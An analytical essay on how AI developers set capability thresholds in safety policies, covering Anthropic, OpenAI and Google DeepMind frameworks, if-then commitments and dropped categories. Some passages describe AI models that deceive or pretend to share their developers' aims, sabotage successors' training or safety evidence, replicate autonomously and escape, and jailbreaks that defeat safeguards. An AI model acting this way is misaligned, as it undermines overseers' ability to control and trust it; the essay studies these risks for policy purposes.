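# Setting capability thresholds for AI before knowing which capabilities matter

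## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once an artificial intelligence (AI) model has it. Safeguards are measures against misuse or theft of a model, or unwanted actions by it, such as filters on its answers, security controls around its files and monitoring of its use. Companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in their safety policies, generally before any model has the ability described. A common example is the ability to give serious help to a person of ordinary scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.

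Developers train a model on very large amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability into it, and they learn much of what it can do afterwards, from testing and use. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own. Looking back over that period, Anthropic (2026) described its policy as an attempt to address risks that are not present when the policy is written but could emerge rapidly.

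### The companies and their levels

Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and lists three revisions since, the latest from April 2026. In the Seoul commitments, made at an AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this sort, and four more joined later.

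Some signatories had not met their commitments by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counted twelve companies with a published policy. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

The three main companies use different terms. Anthropic grades its safeguards in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is a basic set of safeguards, and ASL-3 is a stricter set that the company first activated in May 2025. The term originally covered both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has covered only safeguards, so "ASL-3" refers to the response to a dangerous ability, not the ability itself. OpenAI has used two levels since April 2025. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route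 to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards also during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

### The four parts

Capability thresholds go by different names but have much the same structure. A framework starts with a feared harm, such as mass deaths from a deliberately released virus, and identifies an ability judged to make that harm substantially more likely. The two are linked by a threat model, which is a plausible path by which a model could contribute to the harm. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, makes this step explicit. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need.

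The third part is a test. Companies cannot measure the ability of concern directly, because that would mean giving a model to a would-be attacker and observing the result. They instead use proxy tests, such as a virology exam or a panel of specialists who grade the model's advice.

The last part is the response the developer must make once a model reaches the threshold. It may be a set of safeguards, or a halt until the safeguards are ready. A promise made in advance to respond this way is called an if-then commitment. These commitments vary considerably in strength. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models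 capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the wording now in force is looser.

### One threshold from end to end

That wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The first of its four thresholds covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, which means known ones. The harm is catastrophe, a word Anthropic uses in its plain sense for the most severe outcomes, giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. The policy sets no number of deaths. On the threat model, Anthropic reasoned in a note on a 2025 revision that the danger comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that they would more likely do so through a universal jailbreak (a trick that broadly defeats a model's protections) than through a stolen copy.

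The threshold is the ability to "significantly help" individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. Because the description includes deployment, help with the laboratory stage alone might not be enough. "Significantly" is not quantified, and the policy does not state whether the help should be compared with a search engine, a textbook, last year's models or something else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each specify a comparison in their own versions of the threshold, but they use different ones.

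| Company and date of wording | Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production, or CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High (biological and chemical) | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

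Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, covers the same type of weapon but a very different ability. It concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, and the test is whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model might be very useful to a science graduate and still fall well short of this threshold.

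Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release on 1 September, gives the fullest recent account of the tests. Anthropic ran three automated evaluations for CB-1. In the first, the model worked through two long virology tasks on acquiring a pathogen. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. The second was a multiple-choice virology examination with images, on which the model scored 0.58 and human experts average 0.221. The third tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order and still assemble into a working virus. It met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, but even the "low concern" mark requires all ten. Anthropic plans to retire this last test because the automatic grading may pass designs that would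 not work biologically and reject some that would.

Specialists also worked with the model and graded its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median grade was 2, meaning the advice saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The threshold concerns people with undergraduate training, so these experts' grades are only indirect evidence about it. For much of this work, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without its trained refusals, because a model that declines to answer scores low whatever it knows. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test.

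Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1's capabilities "may cross" the threshold and added that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model does. It treated the model as having crossed, as it had treated earlier models, and called this conservative. In the document's opening summary, the company states more firmly that the model has the ability. Its response therefore followed from a decision to err on the side of caution rather than from any single result.

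The response has two versions. In its own plan, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, a list of measures that includes classifiers (programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. Its recommendation for the whole industry is a standard of proof. A developer should make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of its model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard too, but does not guarantee it against attackers who keep adapting.

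Customers see the result as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

### Risk thresholds, tripwires and compute thresholds

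A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which is a tolerated probability of harm. Suppose a hundred people a year try to build a certain weapon, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success. One attempt will then succeed about every thousand years. If a new model raises each person's chance to one in 1,000, the expected interval falls to ten years. If the developer then adds a filter that denies the model's help to 99 of the hundred, the interval rises to about five hundred years. The filter doesn't change the model's ability, so the model is still past any capability threshold it had crossed. But under a risk threshold of, say, one success in two hundred years, the filtered model would be acceptable and the unfiltered one would not.

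Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 takes this form, but without numbers. Anthropic treated the ability as present and judged the catastrophic risk that remained after safeguards to be low but "still not negligible". In practice, nobody knows how many people would try or how often they would succeed. A threshold based on ability is attractive partly because testers can at least start work on it without those figures.

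The published policies do not clearly separate capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Meta's framework has "risk thresholds", but it defines them by how much a model would help someone carry out a threat scenario, so they are in substance capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's biological threshold refers to additional expected harm, so it includes an estimate of risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage that METR reproduces, asks companies to define their tiers by capability and lets them add risk estimates.

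A tripwire is an observable result or event, such as a test score or an incident, that obliges someone to act. Anyone can read off a score, while testers have to infer the ability behind it. The 0.80 mark on Anthropic's virology tasks is not quite a tripwire, because a higher score is only "notable" and goes into a wider judgement. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests fixed in advance, on the grounds that they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. As a result, outsiders cannot tell what would have changed the company's mind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody had made clear "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". According to METR, xAI and the smaller developer Magic rely much more on benchmark scores, which brings their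 policies closer to tripwires.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, without testing its abilities, and some laws use this figure to define which models they cover. Developers can also use compute to decide when to test a model. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic carried out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. It used the findings to decide which safeguards to apply.

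### Four guesses

The people who wrote these policies had to fill in all four parts before seeing the models the policies were for. They could be wrong about any one part and still be right about the others.

Developers setting thresholds might overlook a harm or give it the wrong weight. Cybersecurity is one of the three areas that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks, but none of Anthropic's four current thresholds covers cyberattacks. Developers might also identify a real harm but describe the wrong ability. If an amateur's main obstacle is getting hold of materials, a model could meet every description of expert advice without helping the amateur much. A model could also remove an obstacle that nobody thought to write down, without coming near a threshold. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind.

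Even if the harm and the ability are both well chosen, the test may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high.

A threshold can also work as intended when nobody is yet able to supply the required response. In 2023 Anthropic left the safeguards above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to define them once it understood more. When it returned to the question, it cited a study by the research institute RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND had judged the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". In version 3.4 Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which tests will decide whether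 a model has passed a threshold or which protections would then be enough.

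## The argument for committing in advance

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace much of the later writing on responsible innovation to this observation. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control gets harder because people and institutions adapt to the technology, and those who gain from it resist change.

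If-then commitments are meant to avoid the dilemma. The developer decides early what it will do, but bears the burden of that decision only if the danger arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, made the fullest public case for it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

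His main example is a would-be attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not keep the model at all.

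The case for making such promises rests on five claims:

1. Safeguards take longer to build than abilities take to appear.
2. Once a valuable model exists, its maker's judgement is biased.
3. People can name the dangerous abilities beforehand.
4. Tests can tell when those abilities arrive.
5. The developer will keep the promise when it is costly.

### Slow safeguards

In 2024 users could bypass almost any model's restrictions through prompting, and nobody knew when developers would be able to prevent it. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data would also take time, because developers have to do it before training starts. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and activated them twenty months later, in May 2025, which gives a rough idea of the time involved. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky recalled how many parts of the company had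 to contribute. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about false alarms, requests for exemptions, and partner firms that offered the models on their own platforms.

The time it takes to build safeguards could also be a reason to start now, unconditionally. A company that had begun work on its filters in 2023, whatever its tests showed, would have been just as ready. Karnofsky favors a conditional promise mostly because strict safeguards burden models that don't need them, and because such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about the future. People who expect dangerous abilities soon will expect the promise to bring safeguards soon, while people who expect those abilities late or never will expect it to require little beyond testing.

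Some safeguards may be out of reach however early the work begins. The next level of Anthropic's earlier policy was generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. In February 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. Staff could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that was enough. He concluded that a target motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. Early warning is therefore most useful for safeguards that people already know how to build and can finish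 in a year or two.

### Biased judgement

A developer with a finished model has spent heavily on it and has customers waiting. It also decides whether the model is too dangerous to sell. A promise made before the model exists is meant to limit the developer's discretion in that decision.

Karnofsky's account of working under such a promise supports the worry about bias but suggests that the promise is an imperfect remedy. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the abilities in question, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The pressure came largely from the promise itself, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. That would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. The promise had moved the bias from judging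 whether a model was safe to release to judging whether it had crossed a threshold, and a harsher penalty for crossing makes the second judgement harder to make honestly. Outside auditors could make that judgement instead, and Karnofsky's 2024 paper counted on such auditors emerging in the long run.

People may also get used to things that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that a cautious person might have written down in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the post, models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and companies should therefore pause. The absence of a pause may be evidence of slipping standards, or people in 2020 may not have realised that such behaviour could appear in systems too weak to do great damage.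 An advance commitment protects against slipping standards, but it does so by giving less weight to anything learned since.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what it required. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically take more effort to write, while standards tend to take more effort to use, because each person must work out what they require and a judge must then do so again. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

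Suppose a regulator must decide which AI models need a certain filter. To use invented figures, a detailed rule takes 100 weeks of expert work to write and one week to apply to each model. A standard, such as "use safeguards adequate to the risk", takes 10 weeks to write and 10 to apply to each model. For three models, the rule takes 103 weeks in total and the standard takes 40. For forty models, the rule takes 140 and the standard takes 410. They take the same amount of work at ten models. But if progress in AI makes the rule obsolete after every five models, and the regulator has to rewrite it each time, the standard takes less work for any number of models.

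The argument also claims that safeguards are slow to build. Without a rule, the developer starts on the filter only after the regulator has judged the first model, so either the release waits or the public goes unprotected while the filter is built. If we count that loss as 120 weeks, the total for three models is now 160 weeks under the standard and 103 under the rule. However, if the rule names the wrong ability, the regulator has wasted 103 weeks and still faces the other 160. On these figures, the rule is worth writing only if it has at least a 64 percent chance of naming the right ability.

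Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. Judged by when they get their content, some capability thresholds are less like rules than they look. Anthropic wrote "significantly help" into its policy beforehand but decides what the phrase means after testing a model, which leaves room for the biased judgement that the promise was meant to exclude.

### Naming the danger

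Karnofsky tried to put the choice of thresholds on a firmer footing in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). "Tripwire capability" is his term for the ability that a capability threshold describes. He complained, mildly, that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, and proposed five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to harm.
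- The safeguards could be difficult to put in place. If they are quick and cheap, a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all likely.
- The potential damage is very high. He looked for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

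The damage criterion rules out some capabilities, such as assisting fraud. A model might be very useful to fraudsters, but after the first incidents banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, which would limit the losses.

Six candidates remained. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where AI could help either non-experts or moderately resourced state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, though Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker there than for some other risks. The last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He called the list a sketch, and none of the threat analysis behind it had yet appeared in an in-depth public report. The list overlaps heavily with the companies' own, but this is weak evidence that the choices are right, because he drew it up after talking to staff at those companies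 and at government AI safety institutes.

Mowshowitz objects to the whole approach. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's April 2025 revision, he complains that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things". To qualify, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or beyond remedy. A model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything might not qualify, because its harm would be gradual and, in theory, reversible. In practice, people might not want to reverse it, because the model would have persuaded them not to. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently capable system to find some route to harm that nobody listed. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which the revision replaced with a plan to update the document once such threats became known. Mowshowitz considers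 this inadequate because the category was meant to cover threats that nobody had yet identified.

The best reply is that a developer has made no binding commitment about a threat it has not listed. It cannot test for that threat or prepare the matching safeguard, and no outsider can show that it broke its word. Karnofsky thought even the listed thresholds left "a lot of room for interpretation", and Mowshowitz himself made a similar complaint about Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

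Still, the reply is weaker than it seems. A developer can commit to looking for unlisted dangers, even if it can't say in advance how it will respond to them. It can also favour safeguards that work against many threats. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that security against theft would probably help with risks "not yet on anyone's radar". By 2026 he was less sure about prioritising model theft, because he worried that this focus had led Anthropic to neglect duller improvements that would have protected it more broadly. And some safeguards hardly help against other threats. For example, a filter that catches questions about viruses does little against political manipulation.

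### Knowing when it has arrived

In the ideal test of Karnofsky's weapons threshold, researchers would give some amateurs basic equipment and the model, give others only the equipment, and see who managed to produce and release a weapon. This test would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can come closer to it with a harmless microbe that presents similar difficulties, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most testing in 2024 therefore used much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology.

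A model that can't answer the questions in an easy test is unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through the whole project, but one that answers them all may or may not be able to. Karnofsky foresaw that models would improve until these tests could no longer offer reassurance. He proposed that developers also describe "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but the developer would have no practical way left to check and should act as though the model might well have it. He also suggested a safety buffer, so that developers start responding when tests show a model nearing the threshold.

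These devices let a developer act despite doubt, but Karnofsky accepted that probably nobody would ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. Anthropic later found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", most clearly in biology, and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A single company can tolerate this, since a mistake results in some unnecessary protection. But "we can't rule it out" is a poor argument for convincing a competitor or a legislature. Karnofsky now says he was mistaken to imagine one recognisable line that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent harm and late enough for governments to take the warning seriously.

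### Keeping the promise

A promise restrains a developer only if it is hard to go back on. Collingridge would probably have been uneasy about such a promise. As Genus and Stirling describe his remedies, he wanted people facing an uncertain technology to keep their options open and prefer decisions they could later correct. Karnofsky shared some of this outlook even in 2024. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he favoured releasing risk policies early and improving them through use, much as companies do with products.

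He also wrote that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He expected companies to experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits to follow, and governments then to write regulation based on what had proved practical. In the meantime, he thought a policy could include an escape clause that let a developer drop its restrictions if a less careful rival was close to building something more capable.

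The clause addresses a real problem, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. According to GovAI, Anthropic's second policy said that if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. But the clause also weakens the promise where it matters most, because when several companies are close together, that condition is most likely to hold just when a pause would be expensive.

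In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, without waiting to use the clause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treated the change as a matter of trust, and a commenter on a LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like this. GovAI's reviewers had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred that Anthropic admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still regretted the loss of the promise, because it had meant that releasing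 a model without adequate protection would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a company will keep a costly promise on its own. A more modest case for thresholds remains, which is that a promise pushes a company to plan ahead and embarrasses it if it breaks its word. Karnofsky says that this was the hope from the start and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim.

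### What Anthropic hoped for

Anthropic had expected its policy to have four effects, and in February 2026 it published its own verdict on them.

| Hoped-for effect | How it was to work | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal forcing | Staff treat safeguards as a condition of training and launching models | Success: the policy led to better filters, and ASL-3 proved feasible |
| Race to the top | Other companies adopt similar policies, and laws may follow | Success: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and some governments began to require published frameworks |
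| Consensus about risk | Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold persuades companies and governments to act | Mostly failed: the evidence was too ambiguous |
| Later joint action | Governments help with safeguards that no company can manage alone | Not achieved: government action was slow, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth |

A company's assessment of its own policy should be treated with some caution, especially on internal forcing, where outsiders can see little. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He plausibly explains that a public goal backed by leadership got busy departments to cooperate. But he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy.

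The race to the top is easier to check, because the other companies' documents are public. They show that the form of the policy spread, but not that strict promises spread with it. The laws Anthropic cites as successes, in California, New York and the European Union, focus on having companies write and publish a framework. Karnofsky observed that policymakers care a great deal about whether companies can adopt a safety practice without slowing the industry down, and so find it much easier to require what developers already do. In February 2026 he saw no law that came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

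## Which capabilities the companies named, added and dropped

The first three threshold policies appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, and their lists of dangerous abilities were similar. All three companies listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that could keep themselves running without human help. The lists have since become less similar. The table compares each company's first list with the one in a later policy: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and, for Google DeepMind, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

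Autonomous replication means a model copies itself onto other computers and obtains the money or computing power to keep the copies running. A "research category" is OpenAI's name for an ability it studies but has set no threshold for.

| Ability | Anthropic, September 2023 → July 2026 | OpenAI, December 2023 → April 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 → April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Part of a general misuse threshold → two thresholds | Threshold → threshold | Threshold for biology only → threshold |
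| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of the misuse threshold → none | Threshold → research category | None → threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Part of the misuse threshold → none | Threshold → threshold | Threshold → threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tentative idea for a later level → threshold | Part of "model autonomy" → threshold | Threshold → threshold |
| Autonomous replication | Threshold → none | Part of "model autonomy" → research category | Threshold → none |
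| Persuasion or manipulation | None → none | Threshold → outside the framework | None → threshold, marked exploratory |
| Sabotage or evasion of human control | None → threshold | Parts of persuasion and autonomy → research categories | None → a lower, "tracked" level |

All three companies started with a threshold that covered autonomous replication, and none of the later policies has one.

### Reasons for the first lists

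The companies chose their lists before they had done much testing. OpenAI's statement for the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023 announced a new team to study catastrophic risks and said it would track cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In December these became the four categories of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), with replication widened into "model autonomy". OpenAI was aiming for the smallest set of abilities needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It called the risk levels it set for each category speculative.

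Anthropic gave a more practical motive. In 2023 it focused its tests on the catastrophes that it thought were most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. Dangerous capabilities that were hard to test were therefore less likely to be included.

Much of the reasoning about weapons and cyberattacks concerns what holds attackers back today and whether defenders could keep up. OpenAI was especially concerned about biological and chemical weapons because they have lower material requirements than nuclear weapons, so a lack of expertise is more of the obstacle. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that a model's help could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

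Defence looks more promising against cyberattacks. OpenAI listed cyberattacks because intrusion skills are scarce and generally learned from experience, so a model that could replace a professional would make attacks better or more numerous. But defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses. Google DeepMind cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend very costly protection against theft of such a model. In 2024 Anthropic cited possible defensive uses as a reason to study the ability before setting any threshold.

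Automated AI research harms nobody directly, but the companies list it because it could produce the other dangerous abilities faster than people can test for them or prepare. Anthropic's 2026 threshold also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training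 of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. An existing model could cross the threshold without further training if its developer gave it more access.

### Anthropic and autonomous replication

Anthropic's first policy required the ASL-3 safeguards for a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "autonomous replication in the lab", which the company defined as a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks. The tasks covered the basic abilities a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world. Anthropic developed the tasks in consultation with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR. Nobody would try to stop the model during the test, so a pass would be weak evidence of how it would fare against people who did.

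Even in 2023 the trigger was only loosely connected to the response. Anthropic did not think a model at this level could escape, because the model would probably fail to get past simple security measures or to persist in the outside world. The security measures Anthropic required were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model. A thief might misuse it or, less probably, improve it until it could spread by itself.

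In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them immediately. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It now believed that the levels of replication it had first considered did not call for ASL-3.

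The new checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model reached it. The checkpoint also gave Anthropic an easy way to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research that the company introduced at the same time, because a model that can't do such tasks can't replace a researcher.

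Anthropic changed its tests before it changed its policy. In a review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had already replaced the original autonomy tasks, which it described as placeholders. It considered the new tests stronger, but conceded that one could read the old policy as requiring it to update the policy's text too.

The reasons for the change are good. Long software tasks are relevant to several dangers, while the original replication tests measured something Anthropic thought fairly harmless. A placeholder can also be useful, because it gets a company to build tests and plan its security before it understands the threat. But Anthropic had also promised to pause if the safeguards for this one were not ready. When a company withdraws such a threshold as its models improve, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is avoiding the pause. They could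 tell more easily if the company had marked the threshold as provisional from the start, as Google DeepMind has done with manipulation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework graded persuasion by the kind of human persuasion a model could provide at almost no cost. At "medium", a model's output was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At "high", it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". At "critical", the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI described this last ability as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy.

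In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. It said its rules already prohibited using its products for political manipulation and that it investigated influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing where content comes from. Finally, it said persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

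Only the last of these reasons explains the removal. OpenAI also builds its models to refuse to help with weapons and promises to work on pandemic preparedness, yet biological weapons stayed on the list. The threshold for harm had barely changed since 2023, when OpenAI already required hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". A weapon for controlling nation-states would seem to meet either version. OpenAI did not say whether it had come to doubt that models would ever be so persuasive or had decided that the harm would come too slowly to count, which is how Mowshowitz read the new criteria.

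Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of their conversations with it, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Flynn and colleagues gave little argument for the threshold. They wrote that it put into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people, and they did not claim that any model was close to reaching it. In April 2026 Google DeepMind still called the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

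The two companies disagree less about the facts than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind also expects harm from manipulation to unfold relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, so it advises against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation. But before listing an ability, OpenAI requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, while Google DeepMind requires a foreseeable path to severe harm. Each company's decision is consistent with its own rule.

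Still, slow harm is a better reason to use mild safeguards than to leave manipulation untested. A company that tests for manipulation may notice its models becoming more effective at it before the damage is widespread, while a company that relies on usage rules and investigations learns mainly about the people it catches. Google DeepMind's choice therefore fits better with what both companies seem to believe. Its threshold will be hard to apply, though, because the framework doesn't list which situations count as high-stakes, and testers would have to judge whether a change of mind in an experiment would lead to severe harm outside it.

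Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote to its 2024 policy, but said it did not yet understand this capability well enough to make commitments about it. None of its 2026 thresholds covers persuasion.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has set thresholds only for abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired. The table applies these criteria to one ability that has thresholds and one that no longer does. OpenAI has not published an assessment like this, so the answers are inferred from its descriptions of the two risks.

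| Criterion | Question | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon (listed) | Helping a group make a nuclear weapon (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Is there an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm? | Yes: the model supplies missing expertise | Doubtful: the group still needs fissile material and special equipment |
| Measurable | Can OpenAI build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm? | Yes, in OpenAI's view | No: much of the necessary information is classified |
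| Severe | Could thousands die or suffer grave injury, or damage reach hundreds of billions of dollars? | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | Was the outcome out of reach for this kind of actor, or at this scale or cost, with the tools of 2021? | Yes | Yes, for a group that could not otherwise have done it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Do people feel the harm at once, or is there no feasible way to undo it? | Yes | Yes |

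The "net new" criterion covers who can make a weapon as well as the weapon itself. Experts have long been able to make some biological weapons, but a novice who could make one with a model's help would count as net new.

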